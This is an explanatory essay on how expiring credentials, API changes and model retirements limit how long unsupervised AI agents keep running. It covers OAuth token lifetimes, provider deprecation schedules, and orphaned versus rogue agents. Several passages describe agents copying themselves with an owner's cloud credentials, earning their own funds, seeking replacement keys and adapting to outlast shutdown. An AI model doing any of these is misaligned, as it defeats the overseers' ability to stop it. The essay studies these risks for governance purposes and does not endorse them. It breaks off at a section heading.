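# Credential expiry, API deprecation and platform updates as limits on the lifespan of unsupervised AI agents

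## What an unsupervised agent depends on and why it might stop working

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks in several steps, acting on files, websites and other software with little human direction. An *unsupervised agent* keeps running with no person watching, directing or maintaining it. It still relies on servers, accounts, passwords and online services that other people control and constantly change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Banks replace payment cards, cloud companies close unpaid accounts, and software makers withdraw old versions of their services. If enough of these changes affect an agent that nobody maintains, it is likely to stop working eventually, even if nobody decides to stop it. Its *passive lifespan*, or shelf life, is how long it keeps working if nobody acts against it and only routine expiry and change affect it.

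### One forgotten agent

Suppose an engineer sets up an agent with OpenClaw, a free, open-source program for running agents. Following OpenClaw's *DigitalOcean* guide, the engineer rents a small server from DigitalOcean, a cloud company, for about $6 a month. The engineer connects the agent to a mailbox, a chat channel and a code repository so it can send the team a weekly summary. The engineer then changes jobs and forgets about the agent, but the server stays on and the team keeps getting the summaries.

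Dodds (2026) sketches a similar case in *When an engineer quits, their AI workflows break or keep running*, a post on the blog of Kody, a product for managing such automations. After an engineer leaves, the team's release notes stop because the instructions for them were stored in the engineer's own assistant. A report on unreliable software tests keeps coming because nobody has wiped the machine that produces it, which still uses the engineer's personal access token.

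The forgotten agent first needs a model to take its next step. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the loop that makes it an agent, in which a surrounding program sends the model a prompt, carries out the action the model chooses, observes the result and repeats. That program, with its instructions and tools, is the *scaffold*, or harness. *SIA* (2026) defines the scaffold as the fixed part of the agent outside the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In OpenClaw, the scaffold includes a few text files that hold the agent's instructions, persona and memory.

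A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers. The agent reaches it through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for one program to send requests to another and get answers back. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can modify such models without restriction. The $6 server has 1 GB of memory, too little to run a model, so OpenClaw recommends a hosted one such as Claude or GPT. The agent therefore works only as long as a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI keeps answering its requests.

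The agent also needs the server, which requires an account in good standing. According to DigitalOcean's *Late Payments* page, the company charges the customer's card on the first of each month. If no card works, the account becomes past due. The customer then cannot create new servers, but existing ones keep running. If the debt remains, DigitalOcean suspends the account and powers the servers down, and later it may delete them permanently. It publishes no timetable for these stages. To undo a suspension, the account owner has to log in, pay and switch the servers back on manually. Use of the model is also billed, usually separately.

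Most of these services ask for a *credential*, a secret or signed document (such as a password, API key, token or certificate) that the service accepts as proof of permission. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts static credentials, which persist, with time-limited tokens, which expire automatically. *Expiry* ends a credential's validity at a time fixed when the service issued it, while *revocation* is a deliberate act that cancels it earlier. For machines that are always on, OpenClaw describes API keys as usually the most predictable option. They suit an engineer who wants the summary to arrive every week, but they also help the agent keep running after the engineer is gone.

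Lastly, the scaffold has to match the services it calls, and both keep changing. Under OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* instructions of May 2026, a user could put a checklist for the agent's periodic checks in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. The newer version described on OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* page no longer reads that file, and somebody has to run a repair command to turn the checklist into a scheduled job. This change does not affect the forgotten agent, because OpenClaw's automatic updates are off by default and the agent's copy stays as the engineer left it. But the services it calls keep changing, so the mismatch between them and the scaffold still grows.

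### Orphaned and rogue agents

The weekly summariser is an *orphaned agent*, meaning that its owner has left, forgotten it or lost track of it, and that it does not resist shutdown. When its password expires, it logs an error that nobody reads. A *rogue agent* acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and may try to keep running, for example by looking for another password.

Companies seem to have plenty of agents in or near the orphaned state. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180, yet they kept their credentials and connections. The share with no owner could be much lower, because some of these agents run only monthly or quarterly and a security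 firm's customers are not a random sample. The count of dormant agents also misses ownerless agents that still run on schedule, such as the weekly summariser. About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start on an unsigned request from outside the company. An agent can therefore sit idle for half a year and still be within its passive lifespan, because it would work if something triggered it.

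Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, blamed the problem on a lack of owners, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) likewise reports that most organisations have no clear owner for the identities their agents use. Part of the reason is how companies manage access. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) explains that their identity systems track people as they join, move and leave. An agent does none of these things, so companies usually give it a service account or a person's own credentials. If an agent uses an engineer's login, it may stop when the engineer leaves and the company closes that login, while an agent on a shared service account would be unaffected.

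Deliberate shutdown, such as a colleague spotting the strange summaries and revoking the token, does not measure the agent's passive lifespan. Deliberate and routine shutdowns can be hard to distinguish. DigitalOcean's suspension of an unpaid account counts as routine because it would happen to any customer who did not pay, but a suspension after a complaint about this agent would be deliberate.

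### Three premises

The argument that unsupervised agents have a natural lifespan runs as follows.

1. The agent's dependencies lapse or change on schedules that it does not control.
2. A lapse stops the agent.
3. The agent cannot renew what has lapsed without a person.

The agent therefore stops within a bounded time. *Renewal* here means getting a new credential or repairing a broken dependency so that the agent can continue.

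The argument requires only one essential dependency to lapse. If the agent cannot act without its model, its server and its account, it stops when it loses any one of them, so an unpaid bill can stop it even if its API key never expires. Arrakis found that 19% of agents used keys and tokens that never expired. For those agents, any deadline has to come from another dependency. If no essential dependency ever lapses, the argument fails and the agent can run indefinitely. The argument partly fails if a provider is certain to change its service one day but has set no latest date. The agent will then stop eventually, but its lifespan has no known upper limit, which the conclusion claims it has.

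Some lapses do not stop the agent. A summariser that loses its chat channel can still read mail and change code, and a past-due account leaves the server running. The agent loses functions gradually, which may be worse than stopping completely, because an agent that can still edit a repository but can no longer report its edits is harder to notice than it was before.

If the agent can renew its own access, each lapse is a task it can handle, and its lifespan depends on its skill and funds rather than on other people's schedules. Renewal can also require no skill from the agent. DigitalOcean's *How to Pay Your Bill* page explains that topping up the balance for hosted models also turns on automatic reloading unless the customer switches it off, and the company then charges the card whenever the balance falls to a set threshold. After the engineer's one payment, the reloading continues until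 the card fails. So the third premise holds only if the agent can't renew its access and no standing arrangement renews it either. A corporate card that somebody in accounts keeps up to date may well provide such an arrangement.

### Four levels of independence

How well the premises hold depends on what the agent can supply for itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels leading to a "self-sovereign" agent, one that acquires the resources to keep itself running and needs no ongoing human participation.

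At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computing and means of payment, as with the weekly summariser. Qu and colleagues call terminating such an agent trivial, since the sponsor need only shut down the process or revoke the credentials. The three premises are strongest at this level, but the claim about termination assumes that the sponsor acts. If nobody tries to stop the agent, it may run for years, until credential expiry or a change to an API or platform stops it.

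A Level 2 agent holds and spends its own money, for instance through a cryptocurrency wallet, and expects to earn at least what it costs to run:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C$$

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over a period such as a week. The right side is what it spends in that period on running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition no longer depends on the engineer's card. But it still depends on a particular host, or on an account that requires a verified identity, and anyone who shuts that down disables the agent, however much money it has.

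Level 3 agents copy themselves. They rent new servers through cloud companies' APIs, transfer their keys, instructions and memory, and treat each machine as disposable. The lineage survives as long as new copies start faster than existing ones are shut down. Losing a server then stops only one copy, which undercuts the premise that a lapse stops the agent. Copying gives much less protection against the loss of a credential, because copies that carry the same API key share its expiry date. Similarly, copies that call the same hosted model all lose it on the same day.

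A Level 4 agent adapts by watching its own results, proposing a change to its tools or code, testing and deploying the change, and rolling it back if things get worse. Qu and colleagues include this loop because platforms change their policies and APIs evolve, which is the same routine change that the lifespan argument relies on. If an agent could adapt this way reliably, the third premise would be false and the conclusion would no longer follow. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed. They also argued that developers have a commercial reason to build one, since account suspensions, API throttling and policy changes are among the main risks to an agent that earns money. This incentive grows as routine change shortens agents' lives.

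### Why a small agent is easy to copy and hard to sustain

The four levels put earning before copying, but an agent can copy itself using somebody else's account. *Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells her OpenClaw agent, BobClaw, to copy itself. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her DigitalOcean credentials to create a server, downloads OpenClaw onto it, copies its own text files across and starts the program. Two agents with the same personality are now running. A *personality self-replicator* is an agent that spreads this way, and the case becomes worrying when Alice is no longer in control or paying attention. eggsyntax credits the idea to RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, where it appears under the label "API only".

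Agents are easy to copy because their files are small. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 KB, and anyone can download the rest of the scaffold. With its history and notes, an agent might fill 1 MB. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills about 1 TB. Over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, the agent's files would take about a second and the model more than nine days.

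The copy is small because it doesn't include the model, so it has to call a provider for every step. According to eggsyntax, people could cut off such an agent through its hosting company, its model provider, its source of funds, or security flaws in the scaffold. A routine lapse in hosting, model access or funds would also affect it. Copying the text files doesn't copy the logins for models and chat channels. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* page explains that these are stored in a different folder, so the new agent has to bring them separately or obtain its own.

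No company can withdraw the model from an agent that runs its own weights, but such an agent needs far larger hardware than a $6 server, and therefore more money. An agent's scaffold can also switch to another provider or to an open-weight model. In March 2026, eggsyntax thought that only the most sophisticated models could sustain a long-running agent, and that a few companies could therefore cut most of these agents off. eggsyntax expected this to change as open models improved.

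Some readers of the essay doubted that the danger was close. One, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, pointed out that an effective agent needed an expensive model, and that their own agent rarely did anything without asking permission. An orphaned agent that behaves this way also depends on someone to grant approval, since an unanswered request can halt it before any credential expires.

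eggsyntax's larger concern is what happens once copies are numerous. The agents that spread best leave the most copies, with small changes in their text files, and over time the population gets better at surviving. Routine expiry would take part in that selection. It would remove the copies that hang on a single key and leave those that have found a second one. Another commenter compared the effect of incomplete countermeasures to antibiotic resistance, and advised against any measure that thins out the replicators in a niche without eliminating them.

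## Which credentials expire and which do not

The weekly summariser holds at least four credentials, one each for the mailbox, the chat channel, the code repository and the model. Only some credentials expire, and expiry matters only if the agent cannot get a replacement by itself. The first two premises of the lifespan argument (dependencies lapse, and a lapse stops the agent) therefore hold only for some types of credential.

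### How software stays logged in without a person

Programs that work with a person's mail or calendar often log in through OAuth 2.0, an open standard that gives a program access to an account without giving it the password. Google documents the sequence for its own services:

1. The developer registers the program with Google and receives an ID for it, usually with a secret.
2. The program sends the user to a Google page. The user logs in and consents to particular permissions, called scopes, such as reading mail.
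3. Google returns a code, which the program exchanges for an *access token* and a *refresh token*.
4. The program attaches the access token to each request for data.
5. When the access token expires, the program presents the refresh token and receives a new access token.

Only the second step needs a person. Jacobsen (2022), in *Use OAuth 2.0 tokens on your website, app, and servers*, explains that a program with offline access can keep refreshing its access token "even when the user isn't present". *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) points out that the browser session starts the process, but its lifetime and the refresh token's are unconnected after that, so an engineer who signs out of everything on the last day of work leaves the agent logged in.

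Access tokens usually last only about an hour, to limit the damage from theft. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* keeps the one-hour default on the department's Microsoft systems because the department could not end a session that used a stolen eight-hour token until the eight hours were up. The policy also tells developers to use refresh tokens so that staff do not have to log in again. An agent that uses refresh tokens can likewise keep running after each access token expires. A weekly summariser would use about 52 access tokens a year, and an agent that works around the clock would use nearly 9,000.

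### What ends the chain

The agent loses access when the refresh token itself stops working. The program then has to ask the user to authorise it again, according to *Refresh Tokens*, a developer guide to OAuth. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) lists Google's reasons for rejecting a refresh token, which include six months without use, withdrawal of consent by the user, a password change if the token covers Gmail, and too many tokens for one user and program. The error often does not identify the reason, so Unified.to advises developers to ask the user to reconnect the account, but nobody sees that request if the agent is orphaned.

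When somebody leaves a company, a password change is the most likely of these events, and the two large providers treat it differently. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, changing a password cancels both access and refresh tokens, but a password expiring cancels neither. An older version of the page exempts programs built on Apps Script, Google's scripting tool, even if they read mail. A summariser written in Apps Script could therefore have kept working after a password reset that cut off the same summariser running on OpenClaw.

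Microsoft separates confidential clients, which are typically programs on a server that can keep a secret, from public clients, such as apps on a phone. If a user changes a password, a public client that logged in with it loses its refresh token. A confidential client keeps its token after a password change, a self-service reset or a sign-out. It loses the token if an administrator resets the password in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre, but not in the Azure portal. So whether a departed engineer's agent loses access to its mailbox can depend on which of these portals the IT department used. Disabling the account is more reliable, because the server can't issue tokens for a disabled user.

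Google has two rules that stop even an agent in regular use. A program whose registration has the status "Testing" gets refresh tokens that last seven days, unless it asks only for basic profile details. If the engineer left the summariser in this status, it would lose access to the mailbox after a week. According to a contributor to *Google OAuth re-authentication issue*, a thread on the forum of the automation platform n8n, once the developer moves the program to production, its tokens last until somebody revokes them or they go unused for six months.

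The other rule applies to companies that use Google Cloud. Their administrators can require staff to log in again every 1 to 24 hours. Google warns that a long-running server job that uses a staff member's login will then fail because nobody is there to log in, and it tells developers not to build such jobs on personal logins. For communication between servers, it offers service accounts, which belong to the program. The program proves its identity by signing a request with a private key, and no user has to consent. Following this advice makes a program more reliable, but it also removes the login requirement that would have stopped the program after everyone had forgotten it.

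Some rules matter mainly to agents that copy themselves. Google allows each account 100 refresh tokens per program, and a login beyond that limit cancels the oldest token without warning. The limit was previously 50, according to documentation quoted by a user in the 2021 forum thread *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*. Providers also differ in how they handle two copies using the same refresh token. Some servers replace the token at each use and treat reuse of the old one as a sign of theft. According to *Refresh Tokens*, they then revoke every token in the chain, so the copies would disable each other. Microsoft also issues a new token at each use but leaves the old one valid, so each copy could continue with its own chain.

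### Idle limits and fixed limits

The OAuth 2.0 standard contains no rule on when refresh tokens expire. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, separates two limits that providers have added since. One is an idle limit, the longest time a program may hold a refresh token without exchanging it. The other is the end of the user's authorisation, which no amount of refreshing can postpone. The token stops working at whichever comes first:

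$$t_{\text{end}} = \min(t_{\text{last}} + \tau,\ A)$$

Here $t_{\text{last}}$ is the time of the last exchange, $\tau$ is the idle limit and $A$ is the time at which the authorisation ends. In Watson's example, the idle limit is 7 days and the user grants access for 10. The token issued on day 0 is valid until day 7. If the program exchanges it on day 2, the replacement is valid until day 9. A token issued in an exchange on day 7 would be valid until day 14 under the idle limit alone, but it lasts only three days because the authorisation ends on day 10. If the program doesn't try to exchange its first token until day 8, the exchange fails because the token expired on day 7, even though the authorisation has two days left.

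The formula separates three situations:

- Expiry that the software renews by itself does not stop a running agent.
- An idle limit stops only a dormant agent, because a running one keeps moving $t_{\text{last}}$ forward.
- Expiry that needs a person to log in again stops running and dormant agents alike, at $A$.

If neither the provider nor the user sets an end to the authorisation, $A$ is infinite and an agent that runs often enough never reaches a deadline. A published program with access to Google data has an infinite $A$ and an idle limit of six months. Microsoft's 90-day refresh token works similarly, since each use brings a new one. The weekly summariser would stay well within both limits. An agent that writes an annual report would exceed both. One that runs on the first day of each quarter, and refreshes its token only then, would exceed Microsoft's limit by a day or two in most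 quarters.

Providers can set a finite $A$. Microsoft's refresh tokens for single-page applications, which run inside a browser, last 24 hours, and any replacement tokens keep the original deadline. Microsoft's customer login service also lets a company set the number of days after which users must log in again, even if their latest refresh token is recent.

Watson's draft would have servers tell the program about both deadlines. *Refresh Tokens* explains that servers currently withhold the refresh token's expiry date because the program could do nothing with it. Watson argues that the program could ask the user to renew in time. That would help people who run background services, but an orphaned agent would be reminding somebody who has left. The draft also permits authorisations with no time limit, or a nominal one such as ten years.

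### Lifetimes at the large providers

Cloud services use a similar chain. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program can request temporary credentials by taking on a role, which is a named set of permissions. The program must already hold a credential to make this request. According to AWS, the temporary credentials last one hour by default, and the role's owner can allow sessions of up to 12 hours. A server with a role attached can also supply temporary credentials to the programs running on it, so an agent there doesn't need to store a permanent key. The agent stays logged in for as long as the server runs and keeps its role.

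The permanent alternative to a temporary credential is an access key, which someone has to revoke once it is no longer needed. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* lists avoiding this step as an advantage of temporary credentials. Datadog (2025), which sells cloud monitoring and security software, describes long-lived cloud credentials as ones that never expire. In the table below, the periods for temporary credentials and refresh tokens come from the providers, the period for the Microsoft access token comes from the Ministry of Justice, and the entries for permanent keys are based on Datadog.

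| Credential | Default lifetime | Longest lifetime | What renewal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role session | 1 hour | 12 hours | Software with another AWS credential, or a server with a role |
| AWS access key | No expiry | No limit | Nothing |
| Google service-account access token | 1 hour | 12 hours | Software with the account's private key |
| Google service-account key | No expiry | No limit | Nothing |
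| Google access token for a user's data | Usually 1 hour | – | Software with a refresh token |
| Google refresh token, published program | No expiry while in use; six months if idle | No limit | Regular use |
| Google refresh token, program in testing | 7 days | 7 days | A person |
| Google Cloud login under session control | Set by the administrator | 24 hours | A person |
| Microsoft access token | 1 hour | – | Software with a refresh token |
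| Microsoft refresh token, most programs | 90 days | Rolls forward with each use | Regular use |
| Microsoft refresh token, single-page application | 24 hours | 24 hours | A live login in a browser |
| API keys for Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and Azure Foundry | Long-lived | – | Nothing while the key is valid |

Only three of these would stop a running agent on a fixed date: the refresh token for a program in testing, the login under session control, and the token for a single-page application. All three are meant for software under development or for people at a keyboard, so an engineer who wants an agent to run unattended has good reason to avoid them.

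An agent cannot act without its model, and the key it uses to reach that model is often long-lived. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini through the cloud had long-lived Gemini keys. On Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies, only 17% used the equivalent keys. Microsoft's Azure Foundry creates long-lived keys by default, and 97% of organisations leave that setting unchanged. Services can add lifetime limits later, as npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, has done for its tokens.

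### How long old credentials keep working

A key with no expiry date works until somebody revokes it or closes the account behind it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how often that happens. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding and managing exposed secrets, scans public code on GitHub for passwords, keys and tokens that developers have published by mistake, and checks, where it can, whether they still work. Of the credentials it confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. Roughly one in twelve of those still working in January 2025 stopped working over the following year.

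Most leaked credentials that stop working seem to do so early. GitGuardian found that 77% of the credentials leaked in 2025 still worked, compared with 70% of those from 2024, 66% from 2023 and 64% from 2022. Nearly a quarter of the newest leaks had already failed, and each earlier year adds only a few points to that share. One explanation is that owners who intend to replace a key do so quickly and the rest never do, though the years may also differ in other ways. Nearly 70% of the 2022 leaks still worked when they were two to three years old, compared with 66% of the 2023 leaks at the same age, so more recent credentials may be failing slightly faster.

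A forgotten agent's key could last longer than these figures suggest. Owners of leaked keys have a strong reason to replace them, and GitGuardian emails many of them (it sent 2.5 million alerts in 2025), but the owner of a key that never leaked gets no such warning. However, the sample probably over-represents long-lived credentials, since an hour-long token may well have expired before anyone tests it. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in showing that old secrets stay dangerous. Finally, the program that used a key may have stopped working even if the key is still valid.

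Web certificates, by comparison, have fixed end dates. GitGuardian and Google studied a million leaked private keys and matched about 45,000 of them to trusted certificates. Half of the matched keys belonged to a certificate that was valid at the time of the leak. By September 2025 only 2,600 certificates were still valid. Fixed expiry probably explains most of that fall, and a planned cut in certificate lifetimes will make such falls faster. The owners did little, and when GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, fewer than 10% responded. The remaining certificates were revoked only after GitGuardian contacted the authorities that had issued them.

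Owners have a reason to leave old keys in place, because replacing one can break whatever depends on it. Developers copy keys into build systems, repositories and packaged software, and share them with other teams and suppliers. When GitGuardian analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had stolen from 6,943 machines, it found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. Many companies set dates for replacing keys, but nothing enforces them. Of the policy breaches that GitGuardian's governance product flagged, 60% were secrets kept past their intended replacement date.

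Survival also varies with the type of credential and where it is stored. On self-hosted GitLab servers left open to the internet, 47% of the cloud credentials that GitGuardian found still worked, but only 2% of the credentials for code-hosting services did. In Docker images, which package software ready to run, 60% of cloud credentials and 40% of code-hosting credentials still worked. Keys inside software that is in use may survive more often because replacing them would interrupt something, and a deployed agent's keys are closer to the Docker case.

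For the 2026 edition of its cloud survey, Datadog examined thousands of its customers' organisations and recorded the age of the oldest active key on each account. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of accounts with a key more than three years old rose from 20% to 30% among AWS user accounts and from about 17% to 29% among Google Cloud service accounts. Among applications registered with Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, the share peaked at about 17% in 2024 and has since fallen to about 13%.

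These figures are the ages of keys still in use, not their full lifespans. They leave out deleted keys, so they make keys look more durable than they are, and some of the old keys belong to systems with attentive owners. Even so, the figures rule out any general three-year limit on AWS or Google Cloud keys. The 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reports that 60% of AWS users with keys had a key more than a year old, and that over half of those users had credentials unused for more than 90 days. By default, Microsoft would have cancelled a refresh token left idle that long, but the AWS keys remained active.

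### What idle limits do to dormant agents

Idle limits should disable some of the dormant agents that Arrakis Security counted in its customers' systems, depending on how each agent logs in. An agent with a Microsoft refresh token could go unused for 60 days and still work. One with a Google refresh token would reach its six-month idle limit at about the time it joined the 44% that had not run for 180 days, unless its platform refreshes connections in the background. Agents with embedded keys that never expire would have no idle limit.

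Arrakis, which sells protection against forgotten agents, measured dormancy from each agent's last recorded run. Pogorelec reports that dormant agents keep their credentials but does not report testing each one, so some of the 44% may hold tokens that no longer work. The figures are good evidence that companies leave idle agents switched on, but weaker evidence of how many of those agents could still act.

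An outsider can also reset the idle clock, by accident or on purpose. Of the agents Arrakis examined, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, meaning they accepted a request to start without being able to verify who had sent it. In some cases, knowing the web address was enough. If such an agent refreshes its token when it runs, one stray request every few months would keep it within Google's limit for as long as the authorisation lasts. Some agents could also pass a task to another agent that runs under its own credentials. An agent that has lost access to a database might therefore still get the contents from a colleague's agent that has access.

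### Tokens that outlast the reason for them

All these limits depend on the time since a credential was issued or last used, so a credential can remain valid after the engineer has left or the team no longer wants the summary. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. The paper proposes checking each action when the agent attempts it, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start.

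Researchers on AI agents have given little attention to withdrawing a token once it is no longer needed. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that carry memories, permissions and credentials from one task to the next. They found almost no work on retiring a token when its authority lapses, or on tracing which credential had permitted which action. Only 72 of the works dealt with authority at all. They describe their collection as a map of one field, not a complete census, and internet engineers do work on expiry, as Watson's draft shows. But the draft ends access on a date chosen in advance, which may fall well before the need for access has passed or years after.

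*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) analysed how eight production agents store and apply users' approvals, then tested three agent systems. Approvals that users had properly given could still be exploited after circumstances had changed. Matching each approval more closely to the action it covered reduced the problem but did not remove it, because time still passes between the approval and the action.

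One remedy is to issue short-lived credentials that the agent must keep renewing. A stricter version would let them lapse whenever a live supervisor stops sending a signal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that some designers of identity systems with no central provider already make credentials expire quickly, because nobody can reliably tell every service that a credential is no longer valid. The same paper warns that this works badly for agents that run for a long time, since a person or program has to keep reissuing the credentials. If a program reissues them automatically, without checking that anyone still wants the agent, an orphaned agent will get new credentials too.

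## API deprecation and the retirement of hosted models

The weekly summariser's API key may never expire, but the provider will eventually retire the model the agent uses. Providers retire old models several times a year and publish the dates in advance, so of all the agent's dependencies, the model comes closest to having a deadline. The agent can keep working after that date if the provider redirects its requests to a newer model, or if it runs on a model that nobody can withdraw.

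### How a provider withdraws a service

*Deprecation* is the announcement that a provider will withdraw a service, and *retirement* is the date on which the service stops answering. A withdrawal can go through these stages, though many providers skip the third and fourth:

1. The provider publishes a shutdown date and emails the customers who use the service.
2. During the notice period, requests work as before. Some providers turn away new users, as Google Cloud does for the last month before it retires a model.
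3. Some web services add a warning to each response, in a header that programs can read but usually ignore. OpenAI puts the shutdown date in the list of models that a program can request.
4. Some services switch the old version off for a few hours and then restore it, which developers call a brownout. Requests fail during the outage, so customers who missed the emails find out while they can still act.
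5. On the retirement date, requests start to fail for good. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a request for a retired Claude model returns error 404, the web's standard code for something that does not exist.

Every stage before the last is meant to alert a person, and an orphaned agent has nobody to respond. The emails go to an engineer who has left. An agent that runs once a week would probably miss a brownout of a few hours, and if the brownout did make it fail, it would work again the following week.

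Providers also change services they have no plans to withdraw. A *breaking change* causes requests that used to work to fail, or alters the responses so that old programs cannot read them. Other changes, such as a new optional setting, do not affect old programs. In May 2026, Google announced a breaking change to its Interactions API, which connects programs to Gemini models and agents. The "outputs" part of each response would become "steps". Google removed the old format 33 days later. A program still looking for "outputs" would have received a successful response but found no answer in it.

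Anthropic gave old programs more protection when it removed "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Requests that include it fail with error 400 under the API version of 21 October 2026, but programs that specify an earlier version can still use the setting with older models. With Claude 4.7 and later models, any value other than the default fails under the earlier versions too. An agent that uses this setting could therefore run for years and then fail when somebody moves it to a newer model.

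Providers sometimes withdraw an interface while the models behind it stay available. OpenAI's Assistants API let developers build assistants that used tools and remembered a conversation. When OpenAI released a second test version in April 2024, it announced that the first would close by the end of the year, and it later set the date at 18 December. Each request specified a version, so an unmaintained program would have kept requesting the first one and failed after that date, whichever model it used.

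On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would close Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents, and its store of reusable prompts. It told developers to move their prompts into their own code. An orphaned agent that kept its instructions in that store would lose them, whereas an OpenClaw agent keeps its instructions in text files on its own server.

### How long a model lasts

The table below gives the lifetimes of ten models. For Claude and OpenAI models, the lifetime starts on the date in the model's name, which can fall a few weeks before the public release. For Gemini models, it starts on the release date in Google's lists.

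| Model | Start | End | Lifetime | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 92 days |
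| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months | 183 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 183 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months | 103 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 (redirected) | 17 months | 29 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 (redirected) | 8 weeks | None |

Most of these models last between 12 and 20 months, but an agent has only the time left when the engineer chooses the model. A summariser that started on Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 had a year before the model was retired, while one that started in May 2026 had three months.

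Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. An older version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Google promises at least two weeks for previews, but it announced the shutdown of Gemini 3 Pro Preview in its release notes only 11 days in advance.

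An agent that depends on a hosted model has a definite upper limit on its lifespan only once the provider announces a retirement date. Before then, the provider gives only the earliest date on which it might retire the model. Anthropic, for example, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as available until at least 9 November 2027, with no latest date. The equivalent date for Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 15 October 2026, and the model is still active. The argument that model retirement limits an agent's lifespan therefore relies more on providers' habit of retiring models than on any commitment to do so. That habit is strong at Anthropic, which has retired every Claude model it released before October 2025.

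### A dated name and an alias

Suppose two engineers each set up an agent in early January 2026 to write a summary every Monday, and both leave their companies in February. One agent uses "claude-sonnet-4-20250514", a model version pinned by its date. The other uses "gemini-flash-latest", an alias that Google can switch to a different model.

On 14 April, Anthropic announces that it will retire Claude Sonnet 4, but the email goes to an engineer who has left the company that runs the agent. The agent's 8 June summary arrives as usual. The model is retired on Monday 15 June, and the agent then gets a 404 error every time it calls the model for its next step. The automation platform Make warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation using Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail when it ran.

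The agent can then lose its other connections too. If it reads mail only in response to the model's output, it last used its mailbox token on 8 June, and Google cancels the token around 8 December, after six months without use. A colleague who found the agent after that would have to log in to the mailbox again as well as choose a new model.

The Gemini summariser keeps running. Google pointed its alias at Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January and at Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, so the agent changed models at least twice in five months without any change to its settings. Its summaries may have become better or worse, but a team that gets a plausible summary every Monday has little reason to check it. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer complained that Gemini 3 Flash made things up 90% of the time on a simple task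 that an older model had handled reliably, though this is only one person's experience. The redirected agent may also be the more dangerous of the two, because a model that nobody has tested in this job now has access to a mailbox and a code repository.

Model names of the same form can lead to different outcomes for an agent. Some names without a date, such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", move to newer models. Others end with the version they stand for. "gpt-5" shuts down on 11 December 2026 together with "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and "claude-opus-4-5" retires with its dated version in January 2027. Google has begun to redirect names that used to mean one specific model. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026.

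Redirection does not guarantee that the agent still works. Gemini 3.8 Flash has stricter rules for function calling, in which a model outputs a request for a program to run a tool, and it no longer accepts some older settings. An agent depends on function calling far more than a simple chatbot does, so it is more likely to break. The move from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, due on 15 December, should be smoother because both accept the same requests. But Carbon can use more tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) on complex tasks, so an agent could use up a prepaid balance sooner.

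### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

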